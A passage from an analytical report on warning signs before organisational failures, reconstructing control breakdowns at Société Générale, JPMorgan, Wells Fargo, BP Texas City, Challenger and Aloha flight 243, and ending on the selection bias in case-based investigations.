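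The figure of 39 alerts is the most useful, but no one person saw them all. Kerviel varied his fictitious trades so that he would seldom have to explain himself to the same people. Only seven of the alerts came before April 2007, when his hidden position was already above €5 billion.

### Why following the procedures was not enough

The inspectors' central finding was that control staff had mostly followed the procedures. They found only three cases in which staff did not follow a procedure that might have revealed the fraud.

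Control staff saw their task as clearing up discrepancies. When a strange trade appeared, they asked Kerviel or his assistant about it. He gave an explanation and cancelled or changed the trade, and the discrepancy went away. The procedures did not tell staff to verify the explanation or inform a superior, so they usually did neither, even when the sums were enormous. In June 2007, for example, accountants found that the bank's earnings records and those of a subsidiary differed by €1.1 billion on one set of trades and €0.5 billion on another. They asked the operations department, accepted its answer that someone had entered the wrong counterparty, and did not tell their managers.

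Market risk staff blamed the anomalies on recurring problems with recording trades in the computer systems. The explanation was plausible each time, and it became more familiar with use. Vaughan found a similar pattern at NASA, where repeated damage came to look routine.

Besides failing to act on warnings, the bank lacked several checks that the inspectors thought would probably have revealed the fraud. Nobody monitored cancelled or modified trades, trades with distant start dates, or trades with a placeholder instead of the counterparty's name. Nobody monitored the gross size of positions either, although offsetting a real trade with a fake one increases it.

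Kerviel's managers had more authority than the control staff and less excuse for inaction. Middle-office staff, who process and check trades, told two of them about accounting anomalies in April and May 2007, and neither reacted. In July, one learned that Kerviel's portfolio had twice borrowed €500 million, and asked only whether he needed to renew the loans. Kerviel declared earnings of €43 million for 2007, six times his figure for the previous year and 59% of the desk's total. He attributed €25 million of this to a strategy that could explain only about €3 million. One manager had asked him four times about his reluctance to take holidays, but accepted his explanations.

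In November 2007 the derivatives exchange Eurex sent the bank two letters about Kerviel's trading. Among other things, it asked about the purchase of 6,000 DAX futures, worth nearly €1.2 billion, within two hours. The compliance department passed Kerviel's explanations to his manager to verify, but the manager did not react. The Paris prosecutor said Kerviel had supported his answers with a fake document, The Independent reported. The bank's brokerage subsidiary had also begun to investigate the sudden growth in his business. Its investigators suggested contacting the parent bank, but their managers thought this premature.

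### How the bank found the fraud

In early January 2008, Kerviel changed the supposed counterparty on eight fictitious trades from a Société Générale subsidiary to a small outside firm, a change that finally led to his discovery. On 7 January the risk department's daily report showed a very high exposure to that firm. An employee asked Kerviel about it the next day and later admitted that she had not understood his answer. He cancelled the trades on 9 January, the alert disappeared, and staff closed the matter on 10 January.

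But another team was calculating how much capital the bank needed, using data it had received on 8 January, before the cancellation, which still included the eight trades. On 15 January an employee on this team asked for an explanation, did not understand the answer either, and told his manager. More people became involved, and on 18 January one of them went to see Kerviel. That evening a senior colleague offered to telephone the bank that Kerviel now named as the real counterparty. The call, planned for the Saturday, established that the deal was fictitious.

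Both teams had seen the same trades and received explanations they did not understand. The second team kept asking, told a manager, and got an answer from someone other than Kerviel. The second team was also lucky, because a later copy of the data would not have contained the trades. Control staff could have contacted a counterparty after many of the earlier alerts, at least where Kerviel had named one.

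The inspectors then searched the bank's trading businesses for similar frauds. They looked for Kerviel's techniques and for warning signs such as untaken holidays, letters from exchanges and unusual growth in earnings. As a result, they examined 315 people and concluded that none had used his methods. Such signs justify a closer look, but most people who show them may be innocent.

In *Kerviel case* (2016), Société Générale accepted that some of its controls had been weak but said they failed because of Kerviel's deliberate fraud. Kerviel told prosecutors that the bank's "complacency" had made him think it knew what he was doing, the Los Angeles Times reported. The inspectors found that his superiors had not known about the hidden positions, but the inspectors were investigating their own employer and could not interview his first manager, who had left. Deception helps to explain why control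 staff accepted his answers, but not why the bank left his desk without a supervisor for eleven weeks. The accounting firm PwC also found that the bank had given its control staff too few resources for the volume of trading, according to *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*, another Risk.net article.

### JPMorgan Chase: raising the limit and changing the model

Kerviel's managers said they did not know the size of his bets. JPMorgan's risk reports showed senior managers that a portfolio had exceeded its limits. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reconstructs the case from nearly 90,000 documents and more than 200 recorded calls and message exchanges.

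The portfolio belonged to the Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank did not need for lending. The portfolio held credit derivatives, which work like insurance against companies failing to pay their debts. Buyers of this protection gain if the companies get into trouble, while sellers collect premiums but lose money if that happens. The portfolio was supposed to protect the bank in a credit crisis. Its net notional size, roughly the amount of debt it insured, grew from $4 billion to $51 billion in 2011.

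In December 2011 senior managers told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold. Banks usually do this by selling risky positions, but the traders instead tried to offset their existing positions by selling protection on a huge scale. By the end of March 2012 the portfolio had reached $157 billion. Because the trades were large enough to move the market, traders elsewhere called the unidentified person making them the "London Whale."

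One of the office's limits applied to value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day under ordinary conditions. The bank used a 95% level, so losses should exceed the estimate on about one trading day in 20. On 16 January the office exceeded its own limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. The bank stayed over its limit for four days, and its most senior managers received notices of the breach.

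On 23 January the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million. They could have brought the office back within its limit by ordering the traders to cut their positions. Dimon told the Senate subcommittee that he relied on his risk staff and could normally make such a decision in "seconds". The increase gave the office time to introduce a new risk model, which took effect on 27 January and immediately halved the portfolio's measured risk.

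Nobody lowered the office's limit to match the new model. The bank first reported the office's value at risk for the first quarter as $67 million, below the $95 million limit. It then recalculated the figure using the old method and got $129 million, about a third above the limit. Changing the model had much the same effect as doubling the limit, but it was harder to recognise as an override.

The office's analysts believed the old model exaggerated the risk, but the bank introduced the new one in a way that gave little reason to trust it. Its creator reported to the business whose risk it measured. He also ran it himself, typing data into spreadsheets every trading day, often for hours. The bank's model reviewers had called this process "error prone" but approved the model anyway, and nobody checked whether the office had automated it as planned. The bank later found calculation errors that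 had lowered the model's risk estimates, and it went back to the old model in May.

### More than 330 breaches

From January to April 2012, the office breached its risk limits and loss advisories more than 330 times. The portfolio often breached the same limit repeatedly, and the count includes breaches after the first press reports on 6 April. But by the end of March, the portfolio had already breached all five kinds of limit. It exceeded one limit on its sensitivity to credit prices by 100% in January and by 270% in early February.

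A more specific measure estimated how much the portfolio could lose in a very bad year, at a 99% confidence level. The estimate rose from $2.0 billion on 4 January to $3.2 billion two weeks later. Technical problems then interrupted the calculations for five weeks, and the next result, for 22 February, was $6.3 billion. A senior risk manager at the office said the numbers looked like "garbage", and later explained that he meant unreliable. The portfolio later lost at least $6.2 billion. The close match is partly a coincidence, since the traders kept adding positions, but the estimate was a good reason to investigate.

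The traders were also making their losses look smaller. They had usually valued each derivative near the middle of the range of market prices, but from late January they increasingly chose more favourable prices. By 16 March they had reported losses of $161 million for the year, while a junior trader's private spreadsheet showed losses of $593 million at middle prices. Their colleagues in JPMorgan's investment bank valued identical derivatives differently, and several trading partners disputed the office's prices. In May the bank's controller reviewed the valuations and largely upheld them. The bank reversed that conclusion after listening to recorded calls, and in July it added $660 million to the losses it had reported for the first quarter.

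JPMorgan routinely reported the breaches to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), its main banking supervisor, which also received advance notice of the new risk model. The Senate subcommittee found no evidence that the OCC had examined the breach data or asked about the trading behind them. JPMorgan had also told the OCC that it planned to shrink the portfolio, and it left important performance data out of other reports. A regulator can therefore receive a clear warning in a routine report and still miss the problem.

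On 23 March, the head of the office ordered the traders to stop trading. Journalists connected the trades to JPMorgan on 6 April, and a week later Dimon dismissed their reports as a "tempest in a teapot". The bank disclosed losses of $2 billion on 10 May, and its shares fell 17% in a week. The OCC issued a formal order against the bank on 14 January 2013.

This is mainly a case of managers overriding a control and ignoring its warnings. The office also had no concentration limit, which would have capped how much of one kind of derivative it could hold. JPMorgan's investment bank had such limits for the same products.

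JPMorgan said that the portfolio was a hedge and that the losses were partly due to not having the right limits. But the bank could not produce documents specifying what the portfolio was hedging, and by March the portfolio would have lost money in a credit crisis. A concentration limit could have prevented the largest positions, but the traders had already breached the limits they did have. Four former London employees who played central parts declined to be interviewed, so the investigators reconstructed their views from calls, emails and the bank's interview notes.

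### Wells Fargo: dismissing staff and keeping the sales goals

The harm at Wells Fargo came from a very large number of small acts, rather than from a single huge position as at both trading banks. Its retail division set sales goals for accounts, cards and other products, and raised them year after year. Some employees met their goals by opening accounts that customers had not authorised. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) presents the findings of four independent directors, whose lawyers interviewed 100 people.

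Allegations of improper selling rose fairly steadily from the second quarter of 2007, as did the number of employees who resigned or lost their jobs over it. Consultants also found that the share of new current and savings accounts that had received more than a trivial deposit fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, so the share left practically empty had at least doubled. Customers may leave an account empty for many reasons, including that they never asked for it.

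The warning came too late for these customers, because an allegation that an employee had opened a false account usually meant that the account already existed. Acting on the allegation could have protected only later customers.

Wells Fargo investigated employees and dismissed about 5,300 for improper sales practices. In Reason's terms, this was local repair, because it removed employees who had broken the rules but left the pressure to break them. Regional leaders told the division's senior managers that the sales goals were unrealistic and produced accounts that customers neither needed nor used. The senior managers tolerated these accounts as a by-product of selling and feared that stricter quality checks would also reduce good sales.

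Wells Fargo's central risk, legal and personnel departments might have seen the pattern. But the bank encouraged the head of each business to "run it like you own it", and these departments generally deferred to the division. They also dealt with problems case by case, so they missed chances to measure the whole problem and report it upwards. The chief executive, John Stumpf, believed that a few bad employees were to blame.

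Wells Fargo's managers first presented sales practices to the board as a noteworthy risk in 2014, after a newspaper had exposed abuses in Los Angeles in the last quarter of 2013. In early 2015 they told the board that their corrections were working. According to the directors, the head of the retail division, Carrie Tolstedt, and her risk officer kept the number of dismissals from the board. The board learned the number only from the bank's September 2016 settlements with the Los Angeles city attorney, the OCC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bank agreed to pay $185 million, and as many as 2.1 million accounts may have been unauthorised, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*.

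Allegations peaked in the quarter when the newspaper article appeared, then declined. The bank had slowed the growth of its sales goals in 2013 and now gave the problem more attention. By 2016 more than 95% of new accounts received a real deposit. The improvement supports the directors' conclusion that the goals were the root cause, but closer scrutiny could also have caused it. In September 2016 the bank announced the end of its retail sales goals.

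The main breakdown at Wells Fargo was that managers acted on individual cases but not on the pattern in the warnings. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report blames retail executive for Wells Fargo sales scandal* records that Tolstedt followed her lawyers' advice not to be interviewed, and that the lawyers rejected the directors' findings. The directors thought that Tolstedt and her risk officer had probably wanted to solve the problem in their own way and had not meant to encourage misconduct. Stumpf told Congress that he was "fully accountable".

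The directors were also judging a period when the board was responsible for overseeing the bank. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, criticised them for largely ignoring the board's own role. The directors had some excuse before 2014, and managers withheld an important number. But the board discussed the problem regularly in 2015 and 2016 and still did not know how many people the bank had dismissed.

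### Comparing the lags

Only the Société Générale case clearly follows the expected order, in which a control fails, a warning appears and harm comes later. At JPMorgan, the portfolio was already losing money in early January, before the bank exceeded its limit on 16 January, and managers raised the limit a week later. At Wells Fargo, harm and warnings accumulated together.

A warning can still be valuable after harm has begun. JPMorgan's portfolio had a reported loss of about $100 million in January, less than 2% of the eventual total. Most of the loss appeared after the traders stopped trading on 23 March, but by then they had built a position that was very hard to sell. The useful time to intervene was the nine and a half weeks between the limit breach and 23 March.

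Société Générale had two and a half years to act if we count from the informal reprimand, 19 months from the first alert that the inspectors linked directly to the fraud, about two months from the Eurex letters, and two weeks from the alert of 7 January. The reprimand was the earliest warning, but it concerned a position almost 5,000 times smaller than the final one. JPMorgan's lag would also be longer if we counted from the first half of 2011, when the investment office breached its stress limits eight times. The table starts from January 2012 because it is unclear whether the credit portfolio caused those breaches.

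The last dates in the table are not fully comparable either, because they mark the start of an official inquiry for Société Générale, a formal order for JPMorgan, and a financial settlement for Wells Fargo.

| | Société Générale | JPMorgan Chase | Wells Fargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control failure | By July 2005: no check on cancelled trades | 23 January 2012: managers raise the bank's limit | By 2007: bank does not address the cause of improper sales |
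| First clear warning | July 2005 | 16 January 2012 | Second quarter of 2007, at the latest |
| First known harm | 21 January 2008 | Early January 2012 | By the second quarter of 2007 |
| First publicity | 24 January 2008 | 6 April 2012 | Last quarter of 2013 |
| First official action | 25 January 2008 (inquiry) | 14 January 2013 (order) | September 2016 (settlements) |
| **Lag from warning to harm** | 2½ years | None: losses had begun | None: customers already affected |
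| **Lag from harm to publicity** | 3 days | About 3 months | More than 6 years |
| **Lag from publicity to official action** | 1 day | About 9 months | Almost 3 years |
| **Lag from warning to official action** | 2½ years | About 1 year | About 9 years |

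## Industrial accidents reconstructed by investigators

After an industrial accident, investigators can test the failed controls and read what people wrote about them. At BP's refinery in Texas City, where an explosion killed 15 people and injured 180 in 2005, they took alarms apart and studied five years of control-room data. Nobody there was deceiving the control staff for profit, as Kerviel was, so the case shows how controls can decay without fraud. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger followed years of recorded damage. The Aloha Airlines flight 243 accident is harder to classify, because engineers may have had good reason to believe the aircraft was safe.

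### Texas City: how the tower overflowed

On 23 March 2005, operators were restarting a 170-foot tower that separated light hydrocarbons from heavy ones. Investigators from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency, interviewed 370 people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents for *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the most detailed account of the accident.

The written procedure told operators to fill the bottom of the tower to about 6.5 feet and let liquid flow out to storage. Instead, they pumped liquid in for more than three hours with the outlet valve closed. The control-room operator believed a colleague had told him to keep it closed. Shortly after 1 p.m. the liquid stood at 158 feet, but the gauge showed it at 7.9 feet and falling.

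The liquid spilled into a pipe at the top of the tower, and the rising pressure opened three relief valves. The valves sent the liquid to a blowdown drum, a vessel for collecting such discharges, which had a tall stack open to the air. The drum overflowed, and about 7,600 gallons shot out of the stack in under two minutes. The liquid evaporated into a cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All 15 people who died were contractors who had no part in the start-up. They were in or near temporary trailers, the closest of which stood 121 feet from the drum.

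### Eighteen earlier start-ups

Computer records covered 19 start-ups of the tower between April 2000 and the day of the explosion. In 15 of them, the liquid rose above the range of the gauge, which covered only part of the bottom nine feet. In eight, it stayed out of range for more than an hour. Operators kept both the level and the pressure within limits in only one start-up.

The operators ran the tower too full because they knew that too little liquid could damage a furnace connected to it, and neither their training nor the procedure explained the danger of too much. Over the 19 start-ups, the high-level alarm was active for more than 50 hours and the low-level alarm for just over five. Operators soon stop treating an alarm as a warning when it is active so often in start-ups that end safely.

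In 14 of the 18 earlier start-ups, the level rose above the gauge's range without a disaster. This is weak evidence that the practice was safe. If each of those start-ups had a 5% chance of disaster, all 14 would still end safely about half the time (0.95 to the power of 14). For the same reason, nobody could have predicted from a high level which start-up would end in an explosion, but the high levels did show that the procedure no longer controlled the level.

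Engineers and supervisors told investigators that they had not known about these deviations, although the computer system held the data. BP had a program for recording when equipment went outside its safe operating limits. But nobody had activated the feature that reported these events to managers, and the program had no upper limit for the level in this tower.

### Eight releases from the same drum

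Earlier incidents involving the blowdown drum were also warnings. Investigators found eight serious ones between 1994 and 2004. Two caused fires, and six released flammable vapour that formed a cloud at or near ground level. In February 1994, operators overfilled another tower in the same unit while relying on a faulty level gauge. Relief valves opened and vapour poured from the stack, much as in 2005, but it did not ignite.

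The U.S. Chemical Safety Board wrote in its report's summary that neither BP nor Amoco, the refinery's owner until 1999, had investigated these releases. But the report's detailed chapter and an accompanying statement (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2007) both put the number investigated at three, which is more likely to be right. Investigating an incident did not guarantee a repair. After two incidents in 1994, the refinery planned to review whether the blowdown system was adequate, but never completed the review.

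The company's safety standard required managers making major modifications to replace such drums with safer equipment, like a flare that burns off the gas. In 1997 Amoco replaced the drum with a similar one. BP engineers proposed a flare in 2002, but the refinery chose a cheaper option. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cited a similar drum as unsafe in 1992 but withdrew the citation in a settlement.

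The deaths came 11 years after the first clear warning, if we count from February 1994, and BP owned the refinery for about six of those years. The public learned of the harm at once because the blast broke windows three-quarters of a mile away. Six months later, OSHA reached a settlement with BP that included a $21 million fine.

### Instruments that failed together

Four instruments that should have warned the operators failed: the level gauge, a separate high-level alarm, a sight glass (a window for seeing the level directly) and an alarm on the blowdown drum.

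The gauge measured the buoyancy of an object hanging in the liquid. Once the liquid covered the object completely, the reading depended on the liquid's density instead of its depth. The liquid became less dense as it heated, so the reading fell while the tower filled. Technicians had also calibrated the gauge for the wrong density, using a data sheet that probably dated from 1975.

Worn parts had jammed the separate alarm, and the sight glass was too dirty to see through. The dirty glass also kept technicians from calibrating the gauge properly.

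The alarm on the drum had a damaged float. Technicians usually tested it by pushing the float up with a rod, which could show that the switch worked but not that the float would rise by itself.

Poor maintenance contributed to all of these instrument failures, so they were not independent. Technicians had no written procedures for testing the instruments, and the maintenance software let staff close a work order without doing the work. Managers knew before the start-up that the gauge and sight glass were faulty, yet supervisors signed off equipment checks that nobody had done.

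### Budget cuts, audits and staff warnings

In 1999 BP's chief executive set a target of cutting costs by 25%. The head of one refinery considered this unsafe after years of earlier cuts and refused to make the full cut. The Texas City refinery cut its fixed costs by 23% in a year. The number of control-room operators for the unit and its neighbour fell from two to one, and in 2003 the remaining operator became responsible for a third unit. BP assessed that running all three units took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift under normal conditions. Start-ups took much more work.

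BP learned a good deal about the refinery's condition over the next few years, as the table shows.

| Date | Warning | What BP did |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | A study counts more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years and warns of a major accident | Puts money mainly into infrastructure such as docks and storage tanks |
| 2003 | An audit finds the equipment in poor condition and many safety tasks overdue | Starts a programme focused largely on workers' compliance with rules |
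| March 2004 | A pipe ruptures and causes a $30 million fire | Investigates, and finds that staff felt pressure to put off repairs |
| May and September 2004 | Three workers die in two accidents | Puts more emphasis on following rules |
| January 2005 | A survey of 1,080 employees finds "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" | Site leaders accept the findings two months before the explosion |

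BP responded, but mostly to the wrong problem. Maintenance spending rose 33% in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. A follow-up to the 2002 study had linked the refinery's poor condition to a decade of lower maintenance spending. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP executives still challenged their refineries in 2004 to cut another 25% from their 2005 budgets.

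The site's 2005 safety plan contained the most striking warning, listing as a key risk that "Texas City kills someone in the next 12-18 months". The site's record already suggested that a death in that period was likely. Accidents had killed 23 workers there in the previous 30 years. If those deaths had occurred one at a time and at random, the chance of at least one in any 18 months would have been 68%. The plan correctly identified a dangerous site, but it did not predict an explosion at this tower.

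BP's auditors reviewed the refinery's process safety in 2001 and 2004, but their findings also didn't specifically mention the unit that exploded, which was one of 29 oil refining units on the site. The warnings were still a good reason to inspect the whole refinery. A chronology by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board lists two further serious incidents in other units in July and August 2005, which suggests that the danger was widespread.

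### The Baker panel and the falling injury rate

BP's managers had one reassuring number, the site's injury rate. In July 2004 they told the head of BP's refining business that it was the "best ever", even though the $30 million fire had happened four months earlier and a contractor had died in a fall in May.

The rate counted recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers per year, and BP counted a death as one injury. At a site with 1,800 full-time workers, one death would raise the rate by 0.06, the same as a cut that needed stitches. A fire that hurt nobody would not raise it, even if it nearly killed people.

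After the U.S. Chemical Safety Board urged it to do so, BP set up an independent 11-member panel, chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker, to examine safety at its five US refineries. Bowman (2007), a former panel member, presented the findings to Congress in *Written Statement of Retired Admiral Frank L. "Skip" Bowman*. The panel distinguished personal safety, which concerns hazards such as falls and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions. BP had improved personal safety considerably, but it mistook declining injury rates for evidence that its processes were safe.

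BP collected some data on process safety but combined the figures as it passed them up the company. The formal reports that reached senior executives did not show results for each refinery, so an acceptable average could hide poor results at one of them.

OSHA made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates, so a refinery with few injuries but decaying equipment attracted less attention. After the explosion, OSHA found 301 serious, wilful violations at Texas City.

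The federal investigators blamed cost-cutting for weakening safety. The panel thought BP had not always provided enough resources, but it did not find enough information to conclude whether BP had ever intentionally withheld them to save money. These findings are compatible, since a general budget cut can damage safety without anyone deciding to refuse a particular repair.

The panel's findings also allow a partial comparison of the kind the strong claim needs. The panel found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five refineries, yet only Texas City had a disaster on this scale. Weak controls alone would therefore have been a poor predictor of which refinery would explode. A better predictor appeared in an August 2004 presentation at Texas City, which reported that the site accounted for 45% of the process safety losses at all BP's refineries over five years. Some of that share reflects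 the site's size, however, because Texas City was also BP's largest refinery.

Bowman noted that other companies also used injury rates to judge process safety. Most of them presumably had no comparable explosion. Relying on injury rates, the wrong measure, explains how BP's managers could miss the danger, but the practice was too common to be useful for identifying the companies most at risk.

### Process safety indicators in four tiers

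The panel recommended that BP work with others to develop leading and lagging indicators of process safety for the whole industry. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board called on the American Petroleum Institute (an industry association) and the refinery workers' union to write a standard. In April 2010, the institute published Recommended Practice 754, which sorts events into four tiers, from serious releases to weaknesses in routine safety work.

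The pipe that ruptured at Texas City in March 2004 can illustrate three of the tiers, with an invented example for the other.

| Tier | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences | The pipe ruptures and causes a $30 million fire |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | The pipe leaks and slightly burns one worker |
| 3 | Challenges to the safety systems, such as failed inspections or readings beyond a safe limit | Staff find that the pipe wall has become too thin |
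| 4 | Weaknesses in routine safety work, such as overdue maintenance | An inspector recommends examining the pipe in 2003, but nobody does |

Here the Tier 4 event came first, then the Tier 3 event, then the Tier 1 event. A manager who looked only at Tier 1 would have learned of the problem from the fire. But the pipe is an example chosen after an accident, and most overdue inspections do not lead to fires.

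HSE's 2006 guide, HSG254, pairs two measures for each control instead of ranking events. For the drum alarm at Texas City, managers might have tracked the share of tests done on time and the number of times the liquid rose too high without setting off the alarm. The second measure could have exposed a flaw that the rod test missed.

Smaller events are useful partly because there are more of them. Texas City recorded 399 losses of containment (leaks and other releases) in 2002 and 607 in 2004. If such events occur independently, two yearly totals of this size would typically differ by about 32 (the square root of 399 + 607) by chance alone. These differed by 208, so chance is a poor explanation. Better reporting could have produced some of the increase, but managers had good reason to investigate it.

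The lower tiers are also easier to manipulate. At the end of 2004, staff had completed 79% of process safety tasks on schedule, compared with 95% in 2002 and a target of 90%. The refinery's process safety manager said the figure had fallen since managers removed it from the bonus formula in 2003. The 2002 figure may therefore have been due partly to the bonus and partly to good maintenance. Staff could also close a work order without making the repair, so even a perfect score would have needed checking.

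Under the institute's standard, companies report the top two tiers publicly and use the lower two mainly within their own sites, so outsiders are most likely to see the indicators that arrive latest.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, the same month the new standard appeared, oil and gas escaped from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 people. The standard did not cover this operation. Executives from BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, were visiting that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work.

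Federal chemical accident investigators also examined this disaster and concluded in 2012 that both companies had again focused on personal injuries and had not used indicators that could reveal the danger of a major offshore accident. BP had improved how it measured process safety at its refineries since Texas City, but had not effectively applied the lesson to its drilling.

The presidential commission on the oil spill found a more immediate warning in a test the crew ran a few hours before the explosion. The crew lowered the pressure in the well to check whether the cement at the bottom was holding back the oil and gas. Pressure kept building in the drill pipe, which meant that the seal had failed. The crew accepted a mistaken explanation for the reading, then relied on a second pipe that showed no flow.

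### Challenger: damage to the seals flight by flight

When Challenger broke up in January 1986, NASA's engineers had a record of seal damage going back more than four years. The shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, with a pair of rubber rings sealing each joint, and hot gas was never supposed to reach the rings.

NASA recovered the boosters from 23 of the 24 earlier flights. Seven of these had damage at the joints between segments.

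| Launch | Joint temperature | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | 70°F | One ring eroded |
| February 1984 | 57°F | One ring eroded |
| April 1984 | 63°F | Heat damage to one ring |
| August 1984 | 70°F | One ring eroded |
| January 1985 | 53°F | Two rings eroded, with soot behind both |
| October 1985 | 75°F | Soot behind two rings, but no erosion |
| January 1986 | 58°F | One ring eroded |

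After the first case, these joints came back undamaged for more than two years, so the damage looked like an isolated problem. When it returned in 1984, engineers calculated that gas could erode a ring by 0.090 inches at most. A test showed that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing, so they judged the erosion acceptable. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission on the accident, objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all, so erosion showed that the engineers did not fully understand the joint. He argued that they could not treat the part of the ring that survived as a safety margin.

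After the cold launch of January 1985, the booster manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, told NASA that low temperatures made gas more likely to get past an O-ring, but it still considered the risk acceptable. That April, gas burned through the first O-ring in a different joint, near the nozzle, and damaged the backup. NASA formally restricted launches in response, but waived the restriction for each flight that followed. In July the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in writing that the problem could kill a crew.

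On 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast for the next morning, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight. NASA's booster managers challenged the evidence, partly because gas had also got past the O-rings at 75°F. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. Nobody told NASA's most senior launch officials about the objection. At launch, the joint that failed was at about 28°F. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven crew members died.

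The argument about the 75°F flight shows why undamaged flights matter too. Among the damaged flights alone, temperature seems to make little difference, because some were cold and others warm. The presidential commission added the undamaged flights. All four launches at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer launches whose boosters NASA could inspect. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest launches all being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 250.

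This calculation benefits from hindsight, since we now know to look at temperature. The engineers could not have used it to predict exactly what would happen at 28°F, because they had no flights anywhere near that cold, but that lack of data was a reason to wait. Vaughan's "normalisation of deviance" describes how people gradually came to accept the damage, but the final decision also involved managers overriding a specific warning.

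### Aloha Airlines flight 243: a false theory or poor maintenance?

On 28 April 1988, an 18-foot section of the upper fuselage tore off a Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots landed the plane safely. Downer uses this as the main example of an epistemic accident, which is an accident caused by a false belief that engineers had good reason to hold.

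Engineers held two such beliefs about the 737. They thought metal fatigue cracks grew slowly enough for routine inspections to find them. They also expected that if a crack did break through, metal strips called tear straps would stop it, so that a small flap of fuselage skin would open and let the air out safely. The design allowed for a tear of up to 40 inches.

Boeing had tested both ideas. It pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights the aircraft was designed for, without producing major cracks. It also drove 15-inch blades into a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as predicted. The Aloha aircraft failed after 89,680 flights.

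Downer attributes the difference to what the tests left out. Boeing tested a new, properly bonded fuselage in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, had poorly bonded panels and flew in warm, salty air. Salt water seeped between the panels, corroded them and put extra stress on the rivets. Tiny cracks formed around many neighbouring rivet holes, then suddenly joined into one long crack that the tear straps could not stop. The engineers had not tested for this because they had no reason, based on their theory, to expect it.

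The official investigators put more blame on the airline. *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, a summary by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the probable cause as the failure of Aloha's maintenance programme to detect the damage. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident*, the board approved its conclusions by four votes to one and also criticised Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

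Maintenance staff had plenty of warning signs to find. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, airlines had reported corrosion in these joints since 1970, and Boeing had recommended inspecting them for fatigue cracks since 1974. After the accident, investigators found bulging skin, damaged rivets or flaking paint on almost every 737 in Aloha's fleet. Pilots and maintenance workers had come to regard such signs as normal. Boeing had warned the airline about the deteriorated condition of its most heavily used 737s, but the FAA's inspector was denied access to those findings. One passenger noticed a crack in the fuselage while boarding but did not tell the crew.

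Aloha's inspection schedule also looked stricter than it was. The airline planned a major inspection every 15,000 flying hours, while Boeing recommended one every 20,000. But fatigue in a fuselage depends mainly on the number of flights, because each flight pressurises the cabin. Aloha's aircraft made about twice as many flights per hour as Boeing had assumed, so they made about 50% more flights between major inspections than Boeing's schedule assumed (15,000 × 2 compared with 20,000). The airline also split each major inspection into 52 parts and fitted some of them into overnight checks, so staff had little chance to judge the aircraft as a whole.

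Downer replies that US accident reports customarily assign blame, and that real maintenance always looks worse than the ideal when investigators examine it closely. Aloha insisted it had followed the rules and that its practices were not unusual. Comparing its aircraft with similar 737s at other airlines would help settle this. If those planes were in the same condition, Aloha's poor maintenance would do less to explain why its aircraft was the one that failed.

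In 1987 the FAA ordered airlines to check one pair of joints for cracks, and Aloha's staff missed cracks there that the required method could have detected. But the joint that tore open was a different one, which Boeing had also recommended inspecting but the FAA's order didn't cover. The FAA limited its order to the first pair because those joints seemed more likely to crack and checking every joint would have taken much more work.

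Downer is right that the engineers misunderstood how the fuselage could fail. An inspector in 1987 could have found the corrosion and still expected nothing worse than a small, safe tear. The accident was still avoidable, because the airline could have repaired the corroded joints without knowing how dangerous they were.

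## Statistical studies of control weaknesses and later trouble

Comparing Aloha's aircraft with similar 737s at other airlines would help show whether its maintenance was unusually poor. Disaster investigators rarely make such comparisons, because they start with an organisation that failed. Statistical studies can also include organisations whose controls were just as weak but that came to no harm. Some of the best data come from the United States, where auditors have had to report publicly on many companies' financial controls since 2004.

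### What case investigations cannot measure

Investigators of past disasters can count how many of them followed a control breakdown. To test the strong claim, we need to know how much a breakdown raises the risk of disaster. This formula connects the two:

Risk ratio = (disasters after a breakdown ÷ disasters without one) ÷ (organisations with a breakdown ÷ organisations without one)

The risk ratio is the disaster rate among organisations with a breakdown divided by the rate among the rest. In the earlier example of 1,000 firms, 9 of the 10 firms that had disasters also had a breakdown. If 300 of the 1,000 firms had a breakdown, the disaster rates are 9 in 300 and 1 in 700, which gives a ratio of 21. If 900 had one, the rates are 9 in 900 and 1 in 100, which gives a ratio of 1. Even a perfect investigation of all 10 disasters couldn't distinguish these cases, because it wouldn't show how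 many of the other 990 firms had a breakdown. This is a selection problem, because the investigators chose their cases by how they ended.

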